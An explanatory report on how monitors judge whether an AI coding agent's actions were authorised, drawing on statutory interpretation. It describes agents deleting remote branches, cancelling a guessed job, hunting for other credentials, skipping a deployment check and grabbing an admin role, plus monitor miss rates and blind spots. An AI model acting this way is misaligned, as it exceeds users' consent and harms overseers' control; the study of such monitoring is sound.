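# Judging whether an AI agent's action serves its stated task, with lessons from statutory interpretation

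## What does an overseer decide, and why compare it with reading a statute?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and send messages while it carries out a task. People usually describe the task in ordinary words, which leave a lot unspecified, so somebody has to judge whether each action is something the person asked for. Courts have long made a similar judgement about statutes, the written laws that a legislature passes, and in recent years lawyers and computer scientists have begun to compare the two.

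A case from Anthropic's internal incident log, described in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, shows the problem. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a software project, some kept on a programmer's own machine and some on a remote server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a search pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

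The agent may not have misread anything, since remote branches are still branches and these were presumably old. Anthropic nevertheless lists the deletion as something it now wants to block, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

The principal is whoever gives the instruction, such as a user, an employer or a legislature. The agent acts on it. In agency law, which covers people who act for others, the agent is a person; in the cases below it is usually an AI system. The overseer decides whether the agent's action may stand. An overseer that is itself a model is called a monitor, and monitors now do much of this work. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code in March 2026. The documentation, quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), describes a separate model that decides whether each action "matches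 what you asked for". From August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans use this check unless the user has chosen otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A monitor can let through an action it should have stopped (a false negative) or stop one it should have let through (a false positive).

The stated purpose of a task is easy to confuse with authorisation. The stated purpose is the aim as the principal put it in words, here a tidier set of branches. Authorisation is the principal's consent to a particular action. Deleting the remote branches plainly served the purpose, but it is unclear whether the user had consented to it. Anthropic's instructions to its monitor require an action the user authorised, "not just an action related to the user's goal".

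### How a court applies general words

*Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), a guide for the US Congress, starts with an imaginary law, "No vehicles in the park," that lawyers have argued over for decades. Most readers would say it bans a minivan full of young footballers. It is harder to say whether it bans a bicycle, a pushchair, a drone, an ambulance coming for an injured visitor, or a Second World War truck that the city wants to put on a pedestal as a memorial. Whoever wrote the law may not have thought about any of these.

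Legislatures write in general terms partly because they want a rule to cover a whole category of conduct, including cases nobody has imagined yet, and partly because legislators can sometimes agree only on vague wording. They also leave some gaps by mistake. Once a dispute reaches a court, the judge must decide whether the words cover the facts, even if the law is unclear. Judges can consider how people ordinarily use the disputed word, the rest of the statute, the record of the legislature's debates, and how each reading would work in practice. They rank this evidence differently. Textualists give priority to what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean, while purposivists give priority to what the legislature was trying to achieve.

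Courts also rely on canons, which are standing presumptions about how to read a legal text. Some concern outcomes, such as the presumption that Congress meant to stay within the Constitution. Others concern language, such as the rule against surplusage, under which a court gives every word some effect because it assumes the legislature chose each one for a reason. Applied to the user's request, this rule means that "old" must exclude some branches, so an agent that deleted every branch would have gone outside the instruction. The rule doesn't help decide whether remote branches count.

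### Lieber's housekeeper

The comparison between laws and everyday instructions is much older than computers, and it began on the legal side. Francis Lieber, in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839), wanted to set out how one ought to read laws and constitutions, and he began with a household errand. A housekeeper hands a servant some money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". The order sounds complete, but Lieber counted eight things that the servant has to work out for himself:

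1. He should go at once, or when he has finished his other work, or at the usual hour the next day if the order comes in the evening.
2. The money is to pay for the meat and is not a present.
3. He should buy the sort of meat that this household normally uses for soup.
4. He should get the best he can for a fair price.
5. He should go to the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall, not to some needlessly distant one.
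6. He should bring back the change.
7. He should bring the meat home in good faith, adding nothing disagreeable or harmful.
8. The meat is for the family and not for him.

Lieber argued that spelling all this out would not have helped the housekeeper, because each of the eight terms would need further terms of its own, with no natural place to stop. William Hammond, who edited the 1880 edition, added the example of an English inquest on a fireman who died when a steamboat's boiler exploded. The jurors wrote clause after clause about the boiler, the scalding water, the cinders and the burns, but the court held their finding defective because it did not state the time of the explosion or of the death. Lieber thought that a speaker has to trust the listener's common sense and good faith at some point. The legal scholar Peter Strauss, in *The Courts and the Congress* (1998), emphasizes good faith,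 saying that the servant has to be trying to understand his employer.

Several of the eight terms carry over to a software agent almost unchanged. A password that the user supplies for one job should be used only for that job, like the soup money. The terms about the usual meat and the usual butcher carry over less well, because they depend on the servant knowing the household's habits. In *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, an article on the example and its long use in American law teaching, Eskridge (1995) notes that the order seems straightforward because housekeeper and servant share the same assumptions. An agent new to a project may not know whether the team routinely deletes remote branches or leaves them alone.

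The words themselves can also be unclear, in two ways. An expression is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, and vague if it has one meaning with unclear borders. Lieber gives an example of vagueness from a criminal case, in which one witness swore there was a bench covered with blood and another swore there was a bloody table and no bench. Both were honestly describing the same object, which was rather high and wide for a bench and rather low and narrow for a table.

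The instruction "Clean up old branches" is both ambiguous and vague. "Branches" could mean only the user's local branches or the remote ones as well, and a one-word answer from the user would settle which. "Old" is vague because it has no clear cutoff. A branch last changed three years ago is old and one changed yesterday is not, but for one changed two months ago there may be no fact about what the user meant, because the user never considered it. An overseer can therefore hope to discover the right reading of an ambiguous word, but may have to choose the cutoff for a vague one itself.

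### Law comes to AI alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people actually want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) was an early attempt to bring law into it, through contracts. The paper starts from an ideal that economists call the complete contingent contract, which fixes what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world, and which nobody can write. Even an order for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 is incomplete, since neither side means it to hold if a hurricane wipes out the crop or the peas turn up rotten. Incomplete contracts work anyway because courts and a shared culture supply the missing terms. An AI system has no such backing by default, so the paper proposes research on systems that could fill gaps as people do. It mainly concerns the reward function, the numerical score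 designers use to tell a learning system what to pursue, but the argument applies at least as well to instructions in words.

In *Law Informs Code* (2022), Nay also treated the relationship between a person and an AI as an incomplete contract, and looked to the law for the missing terms. Nay drew especially on legal standards, which are broader than rules such as speed limits and so cover more situations that nobody planned for. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), Caputo compared AI models with judges. He argued that a model extends patterns in its training data to new cases much as a judge extends precedents, and that both need something more when past patterns support several answers.

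The work closest to this report's subject is *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), from Peter Henderson's group at Princeton. It treats the written principles on which developers train models as if they were statutes. In one example, GPT-4 plays a lift operator during a lockdown, bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. It shuts a couple in to protect them, and later releases them on the ground that continued confinement risks doing more harm than good. The model applies the same laws differently the second time. Courts limit this sort of drift by following earlier rulings and by ranking laws that conflict. Government agencies turn vague statutes into detailed regulations, and a court may strike down a law too vague to guide anyone's conduct. The researchers found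 few such safeguards in the way developers train models on written principles.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) have since surveyed the field in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They distinguish work that makes AI systems obey the law from work that borrows the law's methods of interpretation or its structures, such as agency law. An overseer's problem is mostly of the second kind, since the user's request need not involve any law.

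Much of this literature is about standing rules, which a developer writes once and a model then applies in many conversations. Those rules resemble statutes much more than a passing request does. An overseer often has to deal with both the user's request and a general policy, such as a ban on destructive commands. The case for reading the policy roughly as a court reads a statute looks fairly strong, but the request is closer to an everyday instruction, such as telling someone to fetch soupmeat.

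### Where a task differs from a statute

Lieber thought we should read an errand and a law differently. He wrote that we should interpret orders "of a passing nature" by the known purpose of the person who gives them, who leaves out obvious points because the order will not govern many people or later generations. A law has to fix a general rule in advance, and he thought the habit of reading laws closely did more than almost anything else to protect individual liberty.

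There is an old argument for reading instructions more loosely than laws, with more attention to what the speaker wanted and less to the exact words. A looser reading does not always allow the agent to do more. The words "old branches" literally cover the remote ones, but what this user probably wanted is a reason not to delete them.

One reason for looseness is that a user is a single person. In *The Common Law and Statutes* (1999), Strauss describes how members of Congress win their seats separately and vote as they choose, even against a president of their own party. A judge who looks behind the words of a statute for a single aim may find that there was none, or may undo a bargain. The user with the branches had something in mind, however hazily. (Some agents also work under instructions from the company that deploys them, and then there is more than one principal after all.)

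Another reason is that users write casually. The surplusage rule assumes that the drafter weighed each word, which is a reasonable guess about a legislature but a poor one about somebody typing four words between meetings. Fine points of wording are therefore weak evidence of what the user wanted, or that the user consented to anything drastic.

Statutes also need to give fair notice, because citizens have to act on them before any court has interpreted them. Strauss gives the example of an 1893 law that required American railroads to buy safety equipment. The companies had essentially finished spending the money by the time the courts ruled on central questions about the duty, in 1902 and 1904. People in that position need to be able to rely on the text. A user owes an agent no such notice, so an overseer is freer to give weight to things outside the text, such as the team's habits.

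But the absence of that duty also favours strictness, meaning holding the agent to what the user clearly agreed to. Lieber's rule for laws gave the weaker party the benefit of the doubt. The reason for that rule does not obviously apply to a software agent, which faces no fine or prison when an overseer stops it. The people with something to lose are the user, who may have to wait for the work, and the colleagues whose branches are on the server.

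Silence also means different things in the two settings. A law against vehicles in the park leaves a citizen free to do anything else there that no other law forbids. An agent works on someone else's task with someone else's property, so Anthropic's monitor treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. An agent may be more like an official, who has only the powers that a statute grants, and this comparison also favours treating silence as withholding permission.

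Strictness also does less harm when the overseer can ask the principal. A court has to decide its case without asking the legislature what it meant, usually after somebody has already acted. A monitor like Anthropic's decides before the command runs, often while the user is still at the keyboard. Kolt and colleagues point out that agency law sometimes requires a human agent to ask the principal for clarification. Economists have a related idea called planned renegotiation, where the parties leave a contract incomplete because they expect to settle the rest once they know more. The user could have said in a few seconds whether they meant local or remote branches. An agent working through the night has nobody to ask, so its overseer is closer to the judge's position, but the overseer can still leave the branches alone until morning.

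## How do today's monitors decide whether an action was asked for?

Claude Code's monitor, which comes with a setting called auto mode, is a good main case because Anthropic has published how it works, how often it errs and some of the incidents behind it. The company lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager, so that it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. It may be mistaken about what its action will affect. Hostile text in a file or web page may have hijacked it, an attack known as prompt injection. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March that it was not seeing this in practice. The monitor is meant to block a dangerous action whatever the cause, but Anthropic tuned it mainly against overeagerness and honest mistakes, so its decisions depend heavily on how it interprets the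 user's request.

### Which actions the monitor reviews

Most actions never reach the monitor. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely, since reading changes nothing. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because programmers keep earlier versions and can undo an edit. Users can approve particular commands in advance, although auto mode suspends any approval broad enough to let the agent run any code. The monitor reviews the remaining actions, mainly commands to the operating system, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and delegation to another agent.

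A review takes one or two passes. On the first pass, the model is instructed to lean towards blocking and answers yes or no without reasoning. An action that clears this pass goes ahead. If the first pass flags the action, the model gets the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. This saves computation, because most actions need only a one-word answer.

The session continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code asks the user, or shuts the process down if there is nobody to ask.

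### Rules, exceptions and consent

The monitor works through its written instructions in a fixed order. It starts with more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, switching off security logs, running code from untrusted sources, and changing shared systems. It then checks for exceptions, such as one that allows installing a software package if the project already lists it as a requirement. After that, it checks whether the user authorised the action. Throughout, it has to judge what a command would do, so if the agent writes and runs a script, the monitor assesses the script's contents.

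At the consent step, the monitor treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order, and applies the presumption described earlier, that the agent's own choices are unauthorised. But the user's silence counts against the agent only once an action looks dangerous. No block rule covers the hundreds of small choices an agent makes for itself, such as the order in which it runs its tests.

In three other incidents that Anthropic adapted from its log, agents went beyond a request in different ways. In one, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared cluster. The agent looked up the jobs there, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but the agent had guessed which job to cancel, and that job might have belonged to somebody else.

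In another, the agent hit an access error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Whoever issued those credentials may have meant them for a different job, so the agent resembles a servant who is given too little money for soup and searches the drawers for more.

The remaining case is harder. A command to deploy software failed an automatic check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. If the user had asked for the deployment, the agent was doing almost literally what it was told. But the check protected infrastructure that other people might depend on, and a request to deploy software is not obviously a request to skip the check. Anthropic wants the monitor to block the actions in all three cases.

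When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything the first agent requests looks fully authorised from inside the second agent's session. The monitor therefore checks the instruction at handover, while it is still recognisable as the first agent's own choice, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first agent.

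### What the monitor sees

The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands (its tool calls). Anthropic removes the agent's own remarks because they might persuade the monitor that the user had implicitly approved something. It also removes the results of commands, since hostile text usually gets in through them.

The monitor did worse on a test set of overeager actions when Anthropic also showed it the agent's remarks and the command results. Anthropic thinks this is because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more opportunity to influence the decision. When the monitor saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

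The chosen design has a drawback in cases like the cancelled job. If the agent tries to delete a job using a number the user never mentioned, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

Users can give the monitor some of the context it lacks. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the monitor reads the project's standing instructions, so a line such as "never force push" binds the agent and also guides the monitor. Users can also describe, in ordinary prose, which servers and code repositories their organisation trusts and which data is sensitive. The guide recommends writing this description as one would for a new engineer. These notes supply the kind of background that Lieber's servant had without being told, such as which butcher the family usually used.

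### How often it errs

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, used to measure the false positive rate. The second was 52 real cases of overreach that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
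|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoned pass clears nearly all of the harmless actions that the fast pass flags, and without it the monitor would probably be too annoying to use. But it also clears some dangerous ones. Judging by the overreach figures, the fast pass had flagged well over half of the dangerous actions that the monitor ultimately missed, and the reasoned pass then cleared them.

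The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could be anywhere from very roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only overreach that somebody noticed. If people tend to overlook the same things as the monitor, the real rate is higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it saw that the agent was about to force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history and can destroy other people's work. The user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes waiting for review), and the monitor took this to cover the force-push. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the monitor treated that approval as general permission. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

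This is more a mistake of interpretation than of technical understanding. The monitor finds words related to the action but doesn't check whether they cover an action with those consequences. This may also explain why extra reasoning sometimes makes a monitor's judgments worse, since a model that reasons at length has more chances to find a remark it could mistake for permission.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the monitor in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open how much the agent should touch or how much risk it could take. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Many went too far, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those, partly because 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the monitor does not review. Among the 160 actions it did review, the monitor still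 missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

The monitor stopped about 30% of the unauthorised actions and about 32% of the authorised ones, so its decisions on these deliberately ambiguous requests carried almost no information about whether the user had consented. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's figures, because the workload is so different. That seems right, since most real requests are not written to be ambiguous. The test also needs a correct answer for every vague request, and another reader might have judged some of them differently. Still, the monitor seems to do worst on the requests that most need interpretation.

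### What changed when auto mode became the default

By the time auto mode became the default on several plans in August, Anthropic had changed the monitor's rules and given it more information. In auto mode, a hard rule now blocks some actions, mainly sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user requests them. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. If a command could discard unsaved work, the monitor now sees what would be lost before the command runs. It also checks whether a destination is public or private before the agent publishes code there.

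The configuration guide now sets out four levels, in order: hard rules, which have no exceptions; ordinary block rules; exceptions to those block rules; and the user's explicit intent. Explicit intent can lift an ordinary block if the user's message "directly and specifically describes the exact action". Asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. The monitor kept getting this distinction wrong in March. Anthropic has not published a new miss rate on real overreach that would show whether the written rule helped.

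One default changed in the agent's favour. In March, the rules blocked the agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, the version everybody else builds on. The current guide allows this unless the user has asked for a checkpoint, although it still blocks force-pushes. A user who types the same request as in March therefore gives the agent a permission it would not have had then. Courts do something similar when they change a background presumption while the statute's words stay the same.

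The evidence published in August is encouraging but doesn't settle how well the monitor detects whether the user consented to an action. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. The attacks were far more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted, so the 7% can't replace the earlier 17% figure.

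Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how much harm was done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for turned up in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, however, and people doing riskier work may prefer to approve each step themselves, as Anthropic advises for important systems. (In a separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the monitor caught far more planted dangerous commands than the testers did.)

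One action that the monitor stopped inside Anthropic shows the easiest kind of case. Somebody asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The request stated the limit, so the monitor only had to compare the action with it. By November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

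### Monitors that presume the action is fine

Every monitor needs a default for when the evidence doesn't settle whether an action was asked for. Lawyers call this the burden of proof, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Auto mode puts the burden on the agent, at least for actions that match a block rule. Several other monitors give the agent the benefit of the doubt.

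Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, proposed asking whether each action serves the user's task, in place of asking whether it is harmful. A model first extracts a list of tasks from the user's messages. It then gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to each task, and the monitor adds up the scores. For an action e and tasks t₁ to tₙ, the total is

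C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + … + c(e, tₙ)

and the monitor objects only if C(e) is zero. If the user wants to book a meeting room, looking up which rooms are free scores high, as a necessary step. If the user wants to share a budget and hasn't said where it is, searching the recent files gets a middling score, as a reasonable attempt. Emailing Bob when the user named Alice should get zero, and so should posting a summary on social media when the user only wanted to read it.

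No score is negative, so an action passes if it contributes even a little to one task, and each further request from the user can only make passing easier. Deleting the remote branches would almost certainly pass because it contributes directly to cleaning up old branches. The scores don't account for how drastic the action is or whether the user would have agreed to it.

Task Shield works well for its intended purpose. Jia and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, the strongest attack succeeded 47.69% of the time without a defence and 2.07% with Task Shield, and the agent also completed more of the users' tasks. A planted instruction to send money to a stranger usually has nothing to do with what the user wanted, so a threshold of zero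 is enough to catch it. The tests did not cover agents that go too far in carrying out a genuine request.

Meta's AlignmentCheck has a similar aim. According to its documentation, a model compares everything the agent has done with the user's stated objective and flags deviations that suggest malicious behaviour. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presented it as an experimental part of a larger security system that Meta uses in production. Meta's *Alignment Check Scanner Tutorial* gives two example records, one labelled compromised and the other not compromised. An overeager agent that has kept to the user's goal is not compromised in this sense, so the check may not flag it.

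AlignmentCheck also reads the agent's reasoning, which auto mode deliberately hides from its monitor. Both choices make sense. AlignmentCheck looks for hijacking, and a hijacked agent's reasoning may well show where the new goal came from. Auto mode's monitor checks whether the user consented, and the agent's opinion is poor evidence of that but may still be persuasive.

The default is clearest in *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that defends agents against malicious text in tool descriptions. Before each action, a model checks whether the tool is relevant to the task. The model is instructed to answer that the tool is aligned by default, and to object only if it is "completely unrelated to the task". Another check treats the action's details as innocent unless they show clear signs of an attacker.

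Shi and colleagues also tried reversing both defaults, and attacks still almost never succeeded. I expect the burden of proof to matter only in close cases, and a transfer to an attacker's bank account is rarely close. The few failures under the original settings fit this. One came from a request to summarise an article from a chat channel and send it to a colleague, which looked too much like the attack, an instruction to post messages where outsiders could read them. Most disputes about overreach are close in this way, because the agent is doing something related to what the user wanted.

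### Tracing an action back to the user's words

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, put the burden firmly on the agent. Provenance is the record of where something came from, and their system, ProvenanceGuard, lets an action through only if it can trace the action back to the request or to something the agent has since learned. It leaves out actions that merely look things up, and puts the others through three checks:

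1. The tool has to suit the task. If the user says to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends money to Daniel fails.
2. The details need a source. An amount of $300 fails if the user said $30. The match need not be exact, so $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month.
3. The context has to support only one action. If the user says to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it, decline it or ask, so the system blocks the payment and the agent should check with the user.

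For the third and last check, the system asks a model which actions the context would support, without showing it the action the agent proposed. Otherwise the model might find reasons to justify that action. The check is close to a judge asking whether a text has more than one reasonable reading. "Clean up old branches" should fail because the user might mean the local branches or the remote ones. "Cancel my job" might pass the second check, because the agent found the job number in a list, but it should fail the third if the list contained several plausible jobs.

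She and colleagues compared the system with simply asking a model whether an action was misaligned, and averaged the results over 11 models. On 148 records of agents acting on incomplete instructions, the simple question missed 44.3% of the misaligned cases and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. On 62 records of office work with a broader mix of errors, the miss rates were 32.4% and 18.7%. Much of the gain came from the criteria themselves. A single prompt that spelled them out, without the separate stages, missed 14.7% of the misaligned cases in the first set and 20.9% in the second.

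Despite its strictness, ProvenanceGuard intervened less often than the simple question on 326 records of successful office work, in 13.0% against 31.2%. On 34 records that people had judged properly aligned, it intervened more often, in 14.5% against 10.9%, but the sample is too small to show whether that difference is real. Any of these rates would mean a lot of interruptions for someone using an agent all day. They are also far above the 0.4% that Anthropic reports on its own traffic, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

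The method has two weaknesses that matter for programming agents. First, it compares each action with the agent's own plan, so if the agent misunderstood the user when planning, an action can fit the plan and still be unwanted. Second, it can trace the amount and recipient of a bank transfer to their sources, but it can't trace content that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email or a piece of code, so it leaves that content unchecked. A dangerous step in a script that the agent wrote to tidy up a project could therefore go unnoticed.

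## Should an instruction be read by its words or by its purpose?

Task Shield judges an action by the user's aim, while Claude Code's monitor checks whether the user's words describe a risky action before excusing it. Purposivist and textualist judges divide along a similar line when they interpret statutes. Most judges in both camps accept that Congress makes the law and that their job is to carry out its decisions, but they disagree about what a faithful agent should do with an unclear order.

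### Purposivism

The best-known version of the purposivist method comes from *The Legal Process*, teaching materials that Harvard law professors Henry Hart and Albert Sacks developed in the late 1950s. Generations of American lawyers and judges learned from these materials, and according to *The Forgotten Foundations of Hart and Sacks*, the method arguably still dominates scholarship on statutes.

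A court that reads a statute by its purpose first attributes a purpose to it, then picks the reading of the disputed words that best serves that purpose. For Hart and Sacks, the judge presumes that the legislature consisted of "reasonable men pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably", unless the statute unmistakably shows otherwise, rather than trying to discover what each legislator privately hoped for. In practice, as Brannon describes it, the judge asks what problem Congress faced and how the law dealt with it. The judge can look at events before the law passed, the law's title and preamble, similar statutes and the record of the debates. The purpose should also make sense of the law's results across different cases.

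At the second step, the court may not give the words "a meaning they will not bear", and it must respect any established policy that a statute needs clear words to have certain effects. In Hart and Sacks's version of purposivism, the court uses purpose only to choose among meanings that the text can have, although critics sometimes describe purposivism as a licence to ignore the text.

The main argument for reading a law by its purpose is that legislatures pass laws to deal with problems, so an interpreter who ignores the problem will sometimes apply general words where they do no good. Katzmann (2012), a federal appeals judge, argued that courts should also respect the committee reports and similar materials that Congress treats as essential for understanding its statutes, which government agencies already do. Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, pointed out that some legislators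 might not have agreed to a bill without the explanation in the record, so a court that refuses to read the record may miss part of what they agreed to. Purposivists also claim that their method can constrain a judge more than bare text does, since the judge has to explain how the result serves the law's aim.

The first step is easier to challenge. *Interpreting Regulations* recounts a long-standing objection that the presumption is naive about politics, because people who fight bitterly over a bill don't look much like reasonable persons with a common goal. Lord Sales (2024), a British judge, made the more practical point that if purpose can decide what a law means, courts need a way to identify that purpose and decide how much effect to give it.

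### The rector and the ban on foreign labour

In September 1887 the Church of the Holy Trinity in New York hired an English clergyman, E. Walpole Warren, as its rector, and he moved to the city. Two years earlier Congress had made it unlawful to help any foreigner immigrate under a contract "to perform labor or service of any kind". The government sued the church for the penalty and won in the lower court.

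The government had a strong case on the words. A rector serves his church for pay, and "of any kind" looks like an attempt to stop people arguing for exceptions. The Act also listed exceptions for professional actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, but not for clergy. In *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), Justice David Brewer conceded that the contract fell within the letter of the law, but the Supreme Court ruled for the church. Brewer reasoned that an act can be "within the letter of the statute and yet not within the statute" if it lies outside the law's spirit and its makers' intention.

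He drew evidence of the Act's spirit from its title, the problem Congress was addressing, and a Senate committee report. The title mentioned only "labor", which he thought people associated with manual work and not with preaching. Congress had acted because large employers were bringing in many unskilled workers on low-wage contracts, which undercut workers already in the country. Nobody had complained to Congress about too many foreign clergymen. The Senate committee that handled the bill reported that it would have preferred to write "manual labor" and "manual service", but it left the wording alone in the hope of getting the bill through before the session ended, and it expected courts to read the words as covering manual work only.

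Brewer then argued at length that the United States was a Christian nation, citing Columbus's commission, colonial charters, state constitutions, oaths and Sunday laws. In the same opinion, which drew no dissent, he asked whether a bill expressly barring a Catholic church from hiring Cardinal Manning, or a synagogue from hiring an eminent rabbi, would have won a single vote.

The committee report is the best evidence in the opinion, but it supports both sides. It shows that some senators considered the words too broad, and also that they could have narrowed them and chose to put them to a vote unchanged. Some of their colleagues may have voted for the bill because it was broad. The religious argument is weaker because it has almost nothing to do with the 1885 Act in particular and would support exempting churches from many other laws. Brewer may have read some of his own convictions into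 the statute.

Brewer also went further than Hart and Sacks would comfortably allow. "Labor" can mean manual labour, but reading "service of any kind" as manual service strains the words, and he had already admitted that the letter of the statute was against his reading. Modern purposivists mostly accept that clear text takes priority over purpose.

### Textualism

Textualists reject Brewer's approach, but Nelson (2005) noted in *What Is Textualism?* that none of them favours reading words in isolation with a dictionary at hand. Easterbrook, a leading textualist judge, wrote in *Text, History, and Structure in Statutory Interpretation* (1994) that "words are not born with meanings". They get their meaning from context, including the surrounding words, the conventions of the language and the problems the authors were addressing. A textualist judge asks what a skilled and reasonable reader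 would understand the words to mean, given their place in the statute and the rest of the law.

Semantic canons, the canons that concern language, help answer that question. Antonin Scalia, the Supreme Court justice most closely associated with textualism, and the lexicographer Bryan Garner collected many of them in *Reading Law* (2012). They give words their everyday meaning unless the context points to a technical one. Under their omitted-case canon, a court adds nothing to what the text states or reasonably implies, so it doesn't fill the gap if the drafters forgot a situation. Their presumption against ineffectiveness favours a reading that furthers the document's purpose if the text permits that reading. They treat none of these canons as absolute.

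Textualists do use purpose, but under tight conditions. Kovner, a federal judge who once clerked for Scalia, sets out his version of them in *Are We All Textualists Now?* (2025). A judge must draw the purpose from the text itself and describe it as concretely as possible, without presupposing the answer to the case. The judge may not use purpose to contradict the text or add to it, except where the drafters made an obvious clerical error.

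Much of the argument for these conditions concerns how legislatures work. A bill's supporters often need votes from people who want something else, and win them by accepting a limit or an exception, so the finished law deliberately stops short of its main goal. Manning (2006) argues in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?* that legislators can set the limits of a compromise only through detailed wording. If judges later reinterpret the awkward provisions to fit the law's general aim, the people who insisted on those provisions lose what they bargained for, and legislators have no reliable way to set limits in future laws.

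Textualists also doubt that a legislature has a single intention to find, because the text is the only thing its members all voted on. In Easterbrook's view, readers should treat statutes as "public documents, negotiated and approved by many parties".

The remaining argument, from Scalia, is that judges who look for an unexpressed intention will in practice pursue their own objectives. This is partly because a judge can state a law's purpose more or less broadly. If the 1885 Act aimed to keep out cheap manual labour, the church wins easily. If it aimed to protect American workers from foreign competition, an American clergyman who wanted the job at Holy Trinity might have had a complaint. Both descriptions are plausible, so a judge who is free to choose between them can largely choose the result.

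Textualism may not leave judges much less discretion, which would weaken this argument. Textualists still have to decide which context counts and which canon prevails, and they often disagree about what a text means.

### The truck in the park

The "no vehicles in the park" rule comes from a 1958 debate between two legal philosophers. One of them, H. L. A. Hart of Oxford (not Henry Hart), used it in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* to explain how general words work. He thought a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. A car is in the core of "vehicle", while bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are in the penumbra.

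Hart didn't think logic could settle cases in the penumbra. A judge might define a vehicle as something that, like a normal car, runs on land, can carry a person and moves under its own power. That judge would have to ban an electric toy car and let in bicycles, without asking what the rule was for. Hart thought judges should decide such cases in light of social aims. But he insisted that rules have a core of settled meaning, because without one they couldn't control what courts decide at all.

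Lon Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that even the core depends on purpose. He argued that we can exclude a noisy car without stopping to think because any likely aim of the rule, such as quiet or the safety of people strolling, would exclude it. In his example of the war-memorial truck, some local patriots want to put the truck in the park. It is in perfect working order, so it is about as standard a vehicle as one could find, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains the truck as a counterexample to the view Fuller attributed to Hart, that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes a rule's core.

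Fuller gave another example, a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who dozed off sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. The law's wording covers only the passenger. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined only the man with the blanket would be unfaithful to the law.

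A textualist would probably argue that people ordinarily call a working truck a vehicle. The rule has no exception for memorials, and under the omitted-case canon, interpreters should not add one. On this reading, the patriots should ask the council to change the rule. Another textualist might answer that readers take a sign like this to be about things people drive or ride into the park, and that a truck on a pedestal is closer to a statue. Both arguments are reasonable, and both rest on how people would understand the words.

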